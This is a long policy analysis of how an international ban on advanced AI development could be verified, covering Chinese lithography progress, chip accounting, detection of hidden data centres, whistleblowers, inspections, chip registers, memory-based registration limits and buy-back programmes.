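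China is trying to build its own EUV lithography machine. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a prototype existed in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The team finished it in early 2025, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor, according to TechSpot's summary. It had produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) adds that former ASML engineers built it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines. An overseer would therefore have to track retired machines as well as working ones.

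In October 2026, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, Jo described a prototype light source from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026). The company says 90% of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial version in three to five years. Experts told Jo they doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade.

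The prototype's output is 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's first high-volume machines had sources of about 250 watts and printed around 125 wafers an hour. If speed falls in proportion to power, a 15-watt machine would print seven or eight an hour. No commercial factory could compete at that rate, but it would be ample for a secret state project. The main obstacle would be the rest of the machine, especially the mirrors and the precise alignment of each layer.

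China has got further with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older technology that SMIC uses. Its most advanced form, immersion, focuses the light through a film of water. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun producing immersion machines for limited commercial use. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, summarises a *Financial Times* investigation which found that Huawei is coordinating the effort and SMIC is testing one of the machines. That machine contains lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

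Predictions have both underestimated and overestimated Chinese chipmaking. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another American think tank, describes how SMIC reached 7 nanometres in 2022 with older machines, which experts had not thought possible. It also mentions a reported Huawei plan to make 5-nanometre chips with EUV by 2026, but there is still no sign of these chips.

### How long could a factory run without foreign supplies?

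Lithography machines are only one of several inputs that a few companies control.

| Input | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Prototype |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Early production, some with foreign parts |
| Spare parts and service | ASML and its suppliers | Local technicians |
| Advanced photoresist | A few Japanese companies | Mostly for older processes |
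| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Incomplete |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Beginning |

A ban on servicing would probably not stop Chinese factories. ASML's CEO, Fouquet, said in November 2026 that machines in China would keep running if the company's engineers left, because other technicians would soon take over, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026). He did not say for how long, and ASML would lose a steady income if Washington banned the work. But he also said that ASML would no longer know what state the machines were in after a cut-off.

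A country without spare parts could strip some of its machines to keep the others running. If it gave up 15% of its fleet every year, it would still have 44% after five years and 20% after ten. The remaining machines could be enough for a large AI programme. An immersion machine can expose more than 200 wafers an hour. If an AI processor needs 60 exposures and the machine runs 70% of the time, it can print about 20,000 wafers a year, enough for 250,000 H100-equivalents at the yield assumed above.

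Other supplies would run out sooner. Photoresist usually keeps for less than a year, even in cold storage, so a non-member could not stockpile it for long and would have to learn to make it. HBM keeps much longer, but China's huge stockpile has lasted only about two years. According to CSIS, design software is hard to replace because developers would have to start almost from scratch and match decades of industrial experience. Copies already in use might keep working for existing processes, but they would not get updates for new ones.

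A non-member with factories like SMIC's could therefore probably keep some advanced production going for five years or more if it solved the photoresist problem. A country that had to import its first machines would be in a far weaker position.

### How visible is a new factory?

TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began production there in late 2024. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took under three years. Such factories cost many billions of dollars, can draw 100 megawatts or more, and need machines from suppliers who know all their customers. Ansari reports that the technology to monitor the construction of new factories is ready, and that satellite images and electricity data can also show whether an old factory has closed.

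Buying the machines secretly would be difficult as well. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expects to deliver about 65 in 2026. Its planned production for 2027 and 2028 will not meet demand, and some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). But as production expands, the overseer of a future ban will have many more machines to track.

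CSIS warns that the United States might not learn of major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happen. The Shenzhen prototype fits that estimate, since the press reported it almost a year after it was completed, though intelligence agencies may have known earlier. If a new factory takes three years to build, a coalition would still have at least a year to react before it produced any chips.

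A state that reassigned an existing factory would give no such warning. A plant that makes car chips at 28 nanometres looks the same from above when it makes AI chips, so overseers would need access to the building or information from people who work there.

### China inside the agreement

If China joined, inspectors could enter SMIC's factories and those of its memory suppliers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would track every new AI chip from production onwards. The American and Chinese governments would also have to settle how many chips, if any, their factories could make.

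Inspectors would have to be very accurate. If 0.1% of an output of 880,000 H100-equivalents went missing, those 880 would be 11 times as much as a site needs to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. Uncertain yields make this harder. If a factory reported that 34% of its processors work when the true figure was 35%, the difference would be about 25,000 H100-equivalents a year. Inspectors would also need to count the processors reported as defective, test a sample and watch the factory destroy them all.

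This would be a demanding inspection job at a small number of known sites. Each finished chip that uses HBM needs several stacks of it, so inspectors could compare the memory makers' deliveries with the number of chips declared. That check would miss processors that use ordinary memory, as half of Huawei's 2026 output does.

### China outside the agreement

If China stayed outside the agreement, the ban would not cover its chip industry or the data centres that industry supplies. One of these, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, but at 40% utilization it could reach the treaty's compute ceiling in nine hours and match the estimated training compute of GPT-5 in 24 days.

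Controls on memory and machines would slow this industry, as they do now, but would not bring it anywhere near the ban's limits. A coalition could threaten to sabotage or destroy a small country's data centres, but the same threat against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous and hard to believe.

Scher and colleagues accept that China is essential to an agreement. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

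### A coalition without everyone

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, argues that the agreement can work even if some countries never join. It reasons that if the United States, China and their close allies were members, they would control the companies that design AI chips, the factories that make them, and the suppliers of EUV machines and HBM, so an outsider could not produce state-of-the-art hardware. An outsider could not rent it either, because members would gather their chips in monitored data centres and check what remote customers ran on them.

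The rest of the plan is meant to make staying outside unattractive. Members would offer newcomers supervised computing power and technical help, and would pay part of their monitoring costs. They would sanction outsiders and ban imports of their AI services. Members' citizens could not lawfully fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved to a non-member state would risk arrest. If a country still made credible progress towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or destroying hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters.

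The team acknowledges several weaknesses. Monitoring outsiders costs money, which could discourage small countries from joining. A member could secretly move its research abroad. If a non-member rushed to build superintelligence and members doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and race too.

The plan is strongest against countries that have no advanced factories and few AI chips. But it relies too much on non-members' hardware dwindling as chips break or become obsolete. Better algorithms would easily make up for those losses.

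A violator also doesn't need state-of-the-art hardware. The table shows what a country would need to complete a training run in one year. The figures in the 28- and 130-nanometre columns are scaled up from Google's first TPU, with silicon and power tripled to allow for circuits that can train models. Power for the Huawei chips is based on the Inner Mongolia site.

| Training run | Huawei 950 chips | 28 nm chips | 130 nm chips |
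|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 160 (0.2 MW) | 5,200 (0.4 MW) | 520,000 (3 MW) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 (17 MW) | 520,000 (38 MW) | 52 million (310 MW) |

A country with a 28-nanometre factory could make enough chips to exceed the ceiling from a few dozen wafers. A run a hundred times larger would be possible in theory, but supplying half a million chips with memory and getting them to work together would be a huge engineering project. At 130 nanometres, the larger run would be extremely impractical. Controlling EUV therefore mainly protects against large runs. To prevent smaller runs above the ceiling, the coalition would need every country with a 28-nanometre factory to join or at least accept inspections.

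### What changes over decades

ASML began selling immersion machines in the mid-2000s, and China started producing its own in 2026, about 20 years later. ASML's EUV machines entered high-volume production around 2019, so the same delay would give China a working equivalent in the late 2030s. Fouquet's estimate of 10 to 15 years would put it between 2036 and 2041. The EUV delay could be shorter because China is now trying much harder, or longer because EUV is much more difficult.

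A state can also make denser chips without more advanced lithography, by stacking circuits. Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, and hopes by 2031 to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process with 5-nanometre technology. Epoch AI finds that US export controls do not cover most of the machines needed to bond the layers together. Stacking makes defects a bigger problem. If 12% of large processors work and a factory stacks them without testing them first, only about 1% of the pairs will work. Huawei will therefore start with phone chips and does not expect to stack an AI chip until 2030.

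Over the same period, violators would need less hardware. If algorithmic efficiency improved by 50% a year, the rate assumed under the treaty, a result that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take 2.3 × 10^23 after 15 years. About 1,200 of the 28-nanometre chips could do that in a year. So another country might no longer need today's best machines by the time it could copy them. The MIRI team concedes that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's hardware advantage, but expects this would take many years for a country with little compute.

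A ban of about ten years could therefore rely on today's concentration of chipmaking, as long as China was a member. A permanent ban would instead have to bring in each new country that learned to make chips, and keep lowering its limits until they covered factories that now make parts for cars and washing machines.

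## How well could undeclared hardware be found?

Inspectors could look for undeclared hardware by tracing chips from the factory to their present owners and investigating any that are missing, or by looking for buildings that use power, give off heat and employ people as data centres do. Chip records can in principle cover sites of any size. Physical searches need no records, but they find only large sites.

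### Counting chips from the factory onwards

The first method is called compute accounting. For one country, counting from the first AI chip:

missing chips = chips made + imports − exports − chips destroyed − chips declared

Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out. Production is the easiest number to establish because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief.

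Scher and colleagues would get the other numbers from several years of sales records, which governments would collect from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They argue that even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel. Governments might also buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them and use them elsewhere.

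Nvidia did this calculation on a small scale when it catalogued Megaspeed's equipment and found about 50,000 fewer chips than expected. The result showed how many chips were missing, but not where they were or whether anyone had broken a rule.

Outsiders can only do the calculation roughly. Epoch AI's central estimate for all AI chips sold by late 2025 is 18 million H100-equivalents, and its upper estimate is 22 million. The difference is enough to equip 250,000 sites with 16 H100-equivalents each, the draft treaty's registration limit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that estimates for China vary widely, and therefore recommends that cloud companies identify their customers to the US government. Manufacturers' shipping records would remove most of the uncertainty about production, but much less of the uncertainty about resale and scrap.

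An overseer would not have to check every chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and inspectors ask to see n of them, then

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1.5% of chips are missing, a random sample of 200 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But if only 80 of the 21 million AI chips sold by late 2025 are missing, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, the same chance requires a sample of nearly 800,000. Random checks can therefore expose large-scale diversion with a small sample, but they are a poor way to find a single small site.

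### How nuclear accounting compares

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation. They take the material a plant held at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for", and it is rarely zero, because plutonium sticks to pipes, ends up in waste and has to be measured in solution.

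The International Atomic Energy Agency expects an error of about 1% in measuring plutonium at plants that separate it from spent fuel. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kilograms, and the agency assumes that 8 kilograms are enough for a bomb. In 2003 Japan disclosed a shortfall of 206 kilograms at its Tokai plant over about 25 years, about 3% of the plutonium the plant should have separated. Later calculations explained most of the shortfall.

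Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers, but chip inspectors would need to be far more accurate. To notice one bomb's worth of plutonium missing from the 8-tonne plant, inspectors need an accuracy of 0.1%. To notice 80 H100-equivalents missing from Nvidia's output for 2026, they would need an accuracy of one part in 290,000. They might achieve that for new chips that they watch from the factory to a sealed data centre, but they could not for chips that have been resold for years. A chip in storage also gives off no radiation to help inspectors find it.

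Accounting can also cover how owners use declared chips. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that would measure the chips' power draw. If a data centre used more electricity or time than its declared work required, inspectors would suspect that it was also running an undeclared job. This would help at sites the overseer already knows about.

### What is visible at each size

An appendix to the draft treaty sets out how quickly authorities should find clusters of different sizes. The table combines the appendix's figures with a power demand of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling.

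| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration | Power | Uses about as much power as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | 100 MW | A small city |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | 10 MW | A small town |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 1 MW | A hospital |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 100 kW | A supermarket |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | 16 kW | A restaurant |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | 1 kW | A household |

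The times assume that each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. Except for the largest sites, each deadline falls around or just before the time when a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, the runs would take two and a half times as long, which would give the authorities some extra time.

Most AI chips are in a small number of very large facilities. Scher and colleagues therefore expect authorities to register most chips within days but to take much longer to find most clusters. Owners would have to declare their clusters within 120 days, but the appendix allows two years to find the smallest.

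Satellites work well for finding large data centres. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually have a large footprint, their own electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature. The largest also need transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants have similar lines, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit all these facilities to check that none has become a data centre. There are few enough for this to be practical.

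Electricity use and heat are much less useful for finding smaller sites. Nearly all the power a chip uses turns into heat, so a site with an ordinary electricity bill usually looks ordinary on a thermal camera too. The United States has about six million commercial buildings. If a search of electricity records wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 60,000 buildings to rule out. The search might still miss an illicit site if its power use was normal for the building.

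Distributed training also lets many sites train one model together even if each is too small to detect, so tracking chips is more promising than looking for buildings.

### Paper trails

Documents can reveal projects that satellites miss, sometimes before the projects are built. Planning documents showed that 39 data centres in western China were to use about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The developers had named the chips in their permit applications.

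Even armed forces leave procurement records. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses thousands of procurement documents that China's military published over three years, and finds that the military was acquiring advanced American chips.

These buyers had little reason to keep quiet, since owning the chips was legal in China. Under a ban that China had joined, a violator would probably publish much less. Documents from before the ban would still show who had chips at the time, which is one reason to start collecting them early. Scher and colleagues want governments to locate all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents on their own territory before an agreement takes effect, and to gather intelligence on those abroad.

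### Inspections

An inspector inside a large data centre can recognise it immediately by its racks of servers and cooling equipment. Getting inside is harder, especially in another country.

The draft treaty borrows a procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. A government that suspected a violation would first notify the suspected government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the explanation didn't resolve the concern, the government that raised it could ask the treaty's executive council for an inspection.

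A site with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP before the explanation was due. Inspections at this pace can find hardware and evidence, but they cannot be relied on to interrupt a large run. States may also hesitate to request them. By 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, no member had requested a challenge inspection.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of intermediate responses to ambiguous evidence: requests for clarification, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt at particular clusters, and partial penalties. These would let an overseer respond to a suspicion without first proving a violation.

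### People who know

A secret data centre needs researchers, electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Scher and colleagues consider whistleblowers somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory and very useful to foreign inspectors, who have few other ways to learn about a secret state project. They also expect people working on a forbidden project to be unusually willing to report it, because some will fear superintelligence.

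Nuclear safeguards do not protect informants from their own governments. The draft treaty would add protection and asylum, which have Cold War precedents. A 1949 US law let the CIA bring up to 100 people a year into the country, with their families, in the interest of national security, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues also mention paying informants, but warn that governments might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

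The size of a project matters a great deal here. Suppose that each person who knows about it has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. Then

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.999^(people × years)

| Project | People who know | Years | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state project | 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Medium project | 100 | 10 | 63% |
| Site with 16 H100s | 5 | 5 | 2.5% |

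The 0.1% is only an illustration, and people in a state project do not act independently. A government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families, which could make the true chance much lower. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without waiting for someone to come forward. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood agencies with noise and disinformation. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without another country's cooperation.

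### Six layers and their weakest point

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, organise these methods into six layers of verification, each meant to be able to catch violations on its own. Three of the layers are technical, but they help less with hidden clusters than with declared ones.

| Layer | How it would deal with hidden clusters | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips refuse forbidden work | Old chips lack the features, and present security is probably breakable |
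| Network taps, and sensors for power and heat (two layers) | Sealed servers refuse forbidden work; inspectors sample the location of chips | Someone must first find the chips |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report the site | Depends on the staff's number and loyalty |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Depends on how well they lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

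A violator will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors could verify everything that happened in declared data centres, violators would use undeclared ones. For old chips that have already disappeared from the records, only the last three layers are of much use.

The scheme also targets projects that use thousands of chips for months. By design, it excludes smaller users, partly to protect privacy. Enforcing a ban with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would require looking for sites a hundred times smaller. Baker and colleagues do not expect verification to enforce any fixed limit indefinitely. They see it as a way to monitor the most advanced AI and gain time to prepare defences.

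### What the 98.5% estimate refers to

Plan A has the most optimistic figure for a search. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by finding giant data centres and following customer records. The scenario also describes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has some 200 million.

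Those numbers seem inconsistent, since 1.5% of 200 million is 3 million. The project's supplement on covert projects, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, helps explain the difference. It estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) if it started a year before the deal and the United States enforced the plan competently. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

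| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| 80% interval | 0.2–2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% |
| Remainder if a search finds 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% |

The 98.5% therefore looks like the pessimistic end of the interval, rounded, and the 500,000 is an assumption nearer the optimistic end. Alexander also applies the 98.5% to China's own chips, which does not follow, because all of the percentages are shares of the world's compute at the start of the deal. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, roughly its share today, the median project would hide 7.5% of China's chips and the scenario's smaller project would hide 2.5%.

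The estimate covers the share of compute a search would find, which is a poor guide to the share of sites. Because most compute is in giant facilities, authorities could find 98.5% of it and still miss most of the small clusters. The estimate also assumes skilful enforcement. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Missing 1.5% of that would leave 300,000 unfound, less than half of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. To find 98.5%, searchers would have to recover most of those smuggled chips and miss almost nothing else.

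### Would a covert project need more than a decade?

Alexander reports that a project with the missing 1.5% would need somewhat more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The main reason given is that compute drives progress. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, 200 times as many as a covert project with 500,000 would have. Plan A also slows research on algorithms, because a secret project can copy published methods, though not chips.

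That argument is about how soon the project could build a superintelligence, but the project could break the ban's ceiling almost immediately. At 40% utilization, 500,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a half and match the estimated training compute of GPT-5 in four days.

The ten-year estimate also depends on present methods. One commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* says that with a brain-like method of the kind Byrnes expects, the median project could run more than a million AIs at human speed, assuming 10^15 FLOP per second for each. The authors reply that Plan A restricts algorithms for this reason, but the commenter doubts that a secret project would obey the restriction.

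A long ban could be more vulnerable to hidden chips than Plan A. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one of its authors concedes that a project with 100,000 hidden chips would matter little while the rest of the world kept adding compute, but might matter a lot if everyone else had stopped. Over ten years, such a project could make its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and come within a few years of automating AI research.

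A critic in the same discussion is less worried. The critic wants governments to go further than Plan A and destroy chip factories and EUV machines, and expects that countries willing to do so would be too afraid of AI to cheat. If one did cheat, the critic puts the chance that spies would expose it at more than 70%, and thinks other countries would then very likely bomb the site. The critic adds that a hidden AI would need robots and factories to become a military threat, and that these would be easy to notice in a world without much advanced computing.

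Another participant answers that if both governments think AI is dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by going slightly above it. The 70% figure is also one person's guess, although the example of a project with 1,000 staff suggests that it is plausible for a large project.

The threat of bombing depends on recognising a violation in time. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, compares the plan with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect missiles after launch. AI offers no equivalent signal, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree about whether a development is dangerous, and a country might doubt that its rival would act on such evidence. The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by making an undeclared cluster a violation whatever its owner does with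 it, so inspectors would only have to show that the hardware exists.

Hardware fails too slowly to cripple a covert project, although the critic who trusts espionage also expects it to. At Titan's loss rate of about 4% a year, a project that started with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have 330,000 left after ten years. Even if half the chips failed every five years, it would have 125,000 left, more than in the project that the scenario's author worries about.

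### Where detection fails

Power use, staff or a gap in sales records could reveal a project with hundreds of thousands of chips. A site with a few dozen chips is harder to find in these ways because it uses no more power than an ordinary business, a handful of people can run it, and its chips are a tiny fraction of world sales. One or two gaming computers are indistinguishable from those in millions of homes.

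The smallest sites matter least, because a single H100 would need decades to reach the ceiling. Sites with between about 80 and 1,000 H100s are the most dangerous for a ban. At 40% utilization, such a site could complete a prohibited run in about a year at the low end of that range or a month at the high end, while using only as much power as a supermarket or a hospital. Physical searches are unlikely to find it unless someone already has a reason to look at the building. For sites of this size, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on declarations, supply-chain records, black-market investigations and interviews. Police can also pose as buyers or sellers of chips within their own country, but foreign inspectors cannot.

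Searching harder would mean examining the electricity use and premises of millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and most alarms would be false. The best opportunity to catch a small site is when someone tries to buy several dozen AI chips, before the site exists.

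## What controls on making, selling and owning hardware would a ban need?

Rules on sale and ownership can cover hardware that attestation cannot, because they apply to people and companies whatever their chips contain. A seller who receives an order for several dozen AI chips will report it only if the law requires it and names someone to receive the report. The table lists the main proposals. The first is a register of AI chips, and the last, which the AI researcher David Krueger advocates, is closing the factories that make them.

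| Control | Gap it addresses | Main cost | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips and resales | Chips that leave the sales records | Paperwork for makers, sellers and owners | Plan A, Scher and colleagues |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Small sites that can hold large models | More clusters to register | Rahman |
| Monitored sites | Clusters of chips that cannot attest | Moving hardware, less private control | Plan A, Scher and colleagues |
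| Buy-back with amnesty | Old chips in unknown hands | Billions of dollars | Krueger |
| Caps, taxes or permits on consumer chips | Growth in consumer hardware | Dearer electronics | Plan A |
| Redesigned consumer chips | The same, for new devices | Engineering, fewer uses for owners | Plan A |
| Limits on memory and chipmaking machines | Factories outside the agreement | Lost trade | Scher and colleagues |
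| Dismantling the supply chain | All new AI chips | Trillions of dollars in lost business | Krueger |

### A register of chips and owners

A register would record who holds each AI chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, chip factories and their customers would register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need further permission to resell.

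*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, proposes more detailed controls. Governments would give the treaty's agency 14 days' notice before anyone moved an AI chip, and the agency could watch the transfer. Governments would also update their lists of large clusters every 90 days. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the agency had certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from it without permission.

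Resale rules would have helped in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia could not account for about 50,000 chips. With a register, Megaspeed would have had to show that it still had the chips or name the buyers.

The register is useful only if it lists individual chips, even if the duty to move them starts at 16 H100-equivalents. Otherwise officials cannot see that one owner has made many small purchases. Rahman compares this with banking, where investigators look for customers who split up payments to stay below the reporting limit.

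The administrative work of registering AI chips is manageable. Companies had sold about 21 million of them by late 2025, while the United States alone registers more than 280 million road vehicles. Rahman rates a chip register combined with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states, with a low burden on everyone else. But a register only covers chips that somebody has entered in it, so chips that have already disappeared will stay missing until their owners come forward or the police find them.

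### Counting memory as well as speed

The draft treaty's registration limit measures only speed, so a site whose chips have a lot of memory can stay below it and still hold a far larger model than 16 H100s could. In May 2026 Rahman therefore proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeded either limit would have to be registered.

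The change would reduce the largest model one unregistered site could train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A violator would need roughly five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. A determined violator could pay that. The larger benefit is that more sites would require more staff, purchases and buildings, which someone might notice.

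The limit would affect few lawful users. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, half the limit, and most research workstations have less. A site with AMD's V80 FPGAs would have to register once it had just over 40 cards, instead of about 905.

The memory limit has two weaknesses. A model of 91 billion parameters is about the right size for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so the limit does not hinder the smallest prohibited run. The limit also counts only high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards and half of Huawei's 2026 chips do not have. Counting all memory attached to an accelerator would include them, but 40 RTX 5090s hold 1,280 gigabytes, so film studios and other businesses that render images would also have to register.

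Either limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. The annotated draft would let the head of the treaty's agency change the threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

### Moving chips to monitored sites

Gathering chips in declared buildings lets a ban rely on guards, cameras and inspectors instead of cryptography, so the approach works even for an A100, which can never attest. The annotated draft would require sites to be few enough for the agency to monitor and within about 12 hours' travel of an international airport for inspectors. Operators would keep AI chips apart from ordinary servers. If the agency could not tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

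The five companies that own most AI compute would mainly have to accept inspectors in data centres they already run. A university with three eight-chip servers would have to give up its own machine room. If a commercial data centre charges $200 a month per kilowatt and each H100 needs one kilowatt, housing the 24 chips would cost about $58,000 a year, roughly a tenth of what the chips cost to buy. The university could still use the chips remotely, but it would lose some privacy and some control over when they run.

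Concentrating chips also creates a risk, because a government that abandoned the agreement would know where to find its country's chips and could seize them within hours. Inspectors could report the seizure, but other governments would have to be ready to respond quickly.

### The arithmetic of a buy-back

Owners of undeclared chips have little reason to register them if doing so exposes an earlier offence. An amnesty removes the threat of punishment, and a buy-back pays owners for the chips they hand in. Krueger's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (April 2026) proposes paying people who hand over unaccounted-for chips, possibly well above the market price.

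The amount that remains afterwards is

hardware left = stock × (1 − compliance)

where compliance is the share of the computing power that owners hand in. At 40% utilization, 80 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. To leave less than one banned run a year, a buy-back must therefore leave fewer than 80 H100-equivalents:

compliance needed = 1 − 80 / stock

The table applies this to four overlapping stocks. It uses Rahman's prices of $7,000 for an A100 and $25,000 for an H100.

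| Stock | H100-equivalents | Compliance needed | Cost of buying all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s and A800s sold since 2022 | 320,000 | 99.975% | $7 billion |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 99.988% | $17 billion |
| AI chips outside the five largest owners | 5 million | 99.998% | $125 billion |
| All AI chips sold by late 2025 | 18 million | 99.9996% | $450 billion |

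The last three costs are probably overestimates, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. If a Blackwell chip costs $40,000 and does the work of 2.5 H100s, the price per H100-equivalent is $16,000, about a third lower.

A coalition that included the United States and China could afford $17 billion, even with a 50% mark-up. The main obstacle is that owners of the smuggled chips would have to hand over all but one H100-equivalent in 8,250, and no voluntary programme is likely to achieve that.

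The formula assumes the worst case, in which one group holds all the remaining chips. If thousands of people held one or two each, nobody could complete a prohibited run without first buying or linking most of them. A buy-back that missed a few hundred scattered chips would therefore be much safer than one that missed a single site with 100. Officials should focus most on large holdings and keep policing sales after the buy-back ends.

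Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If they improve by 50% a year, the rate Rahman assumes under the treaty, then five years from now about ten H100s could produce in a year what takes 80 today. The required compliance for the smuggled chips would then be 99.998%.

If a government pays owners more than the market price for their chips, people may import or make chips just to sell them to the programme. The government can prevent this by paying only for chips whose serial numbers show that they left the factory before the programme was announced. Payments that start high and fall every month would give owners a reason to sell early. As chips become scarce, violators will offer more for them, and late in the programme the government may have to compete with those offers.

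### Guns, machine guns and refrigerants

Australia bought back about 650,000 guns in 1996 and 1997, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur. It banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and paid for the programme with a temporary levy on income tax. Several states had never registered ordinary rifles, so nobody knew how many of the banned guns existed. Compliance was between 43% and 65%, assuming there were between 1.5 million and 1 million of them. A national amnesty in 2017, which paid no compensation, still brought in about 57,000 guns.

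New Zealand held a similar buy-back in 2019, after the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch. Owners received up to 95% of the price of a new gun and handed in about 60,000 prohibited ones. Consultants had estimated that the country had between 55,000 and 240,000, so owners handed in between a quarter and nearly all of them. Both countries would have known what share they had collected if they had registered the guns beforehand. A chip register could let a government measure compliance with a later buy-back.

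The United States, by contrast, has registered machine guns since 1934. It held a month-long amnesty in 1968 for owners who had not complied, and closed the register to new civilian guns in 1986. Owners can still sell about 176,000 registered machine guns, subject to official approval. Because the supply is fixed, one typically costs $20,000 or more, many times the price of a similar semi-automatic rifle. Registered owners can lose these valuable guns if they break the rules, so they have a strong reason to comply.

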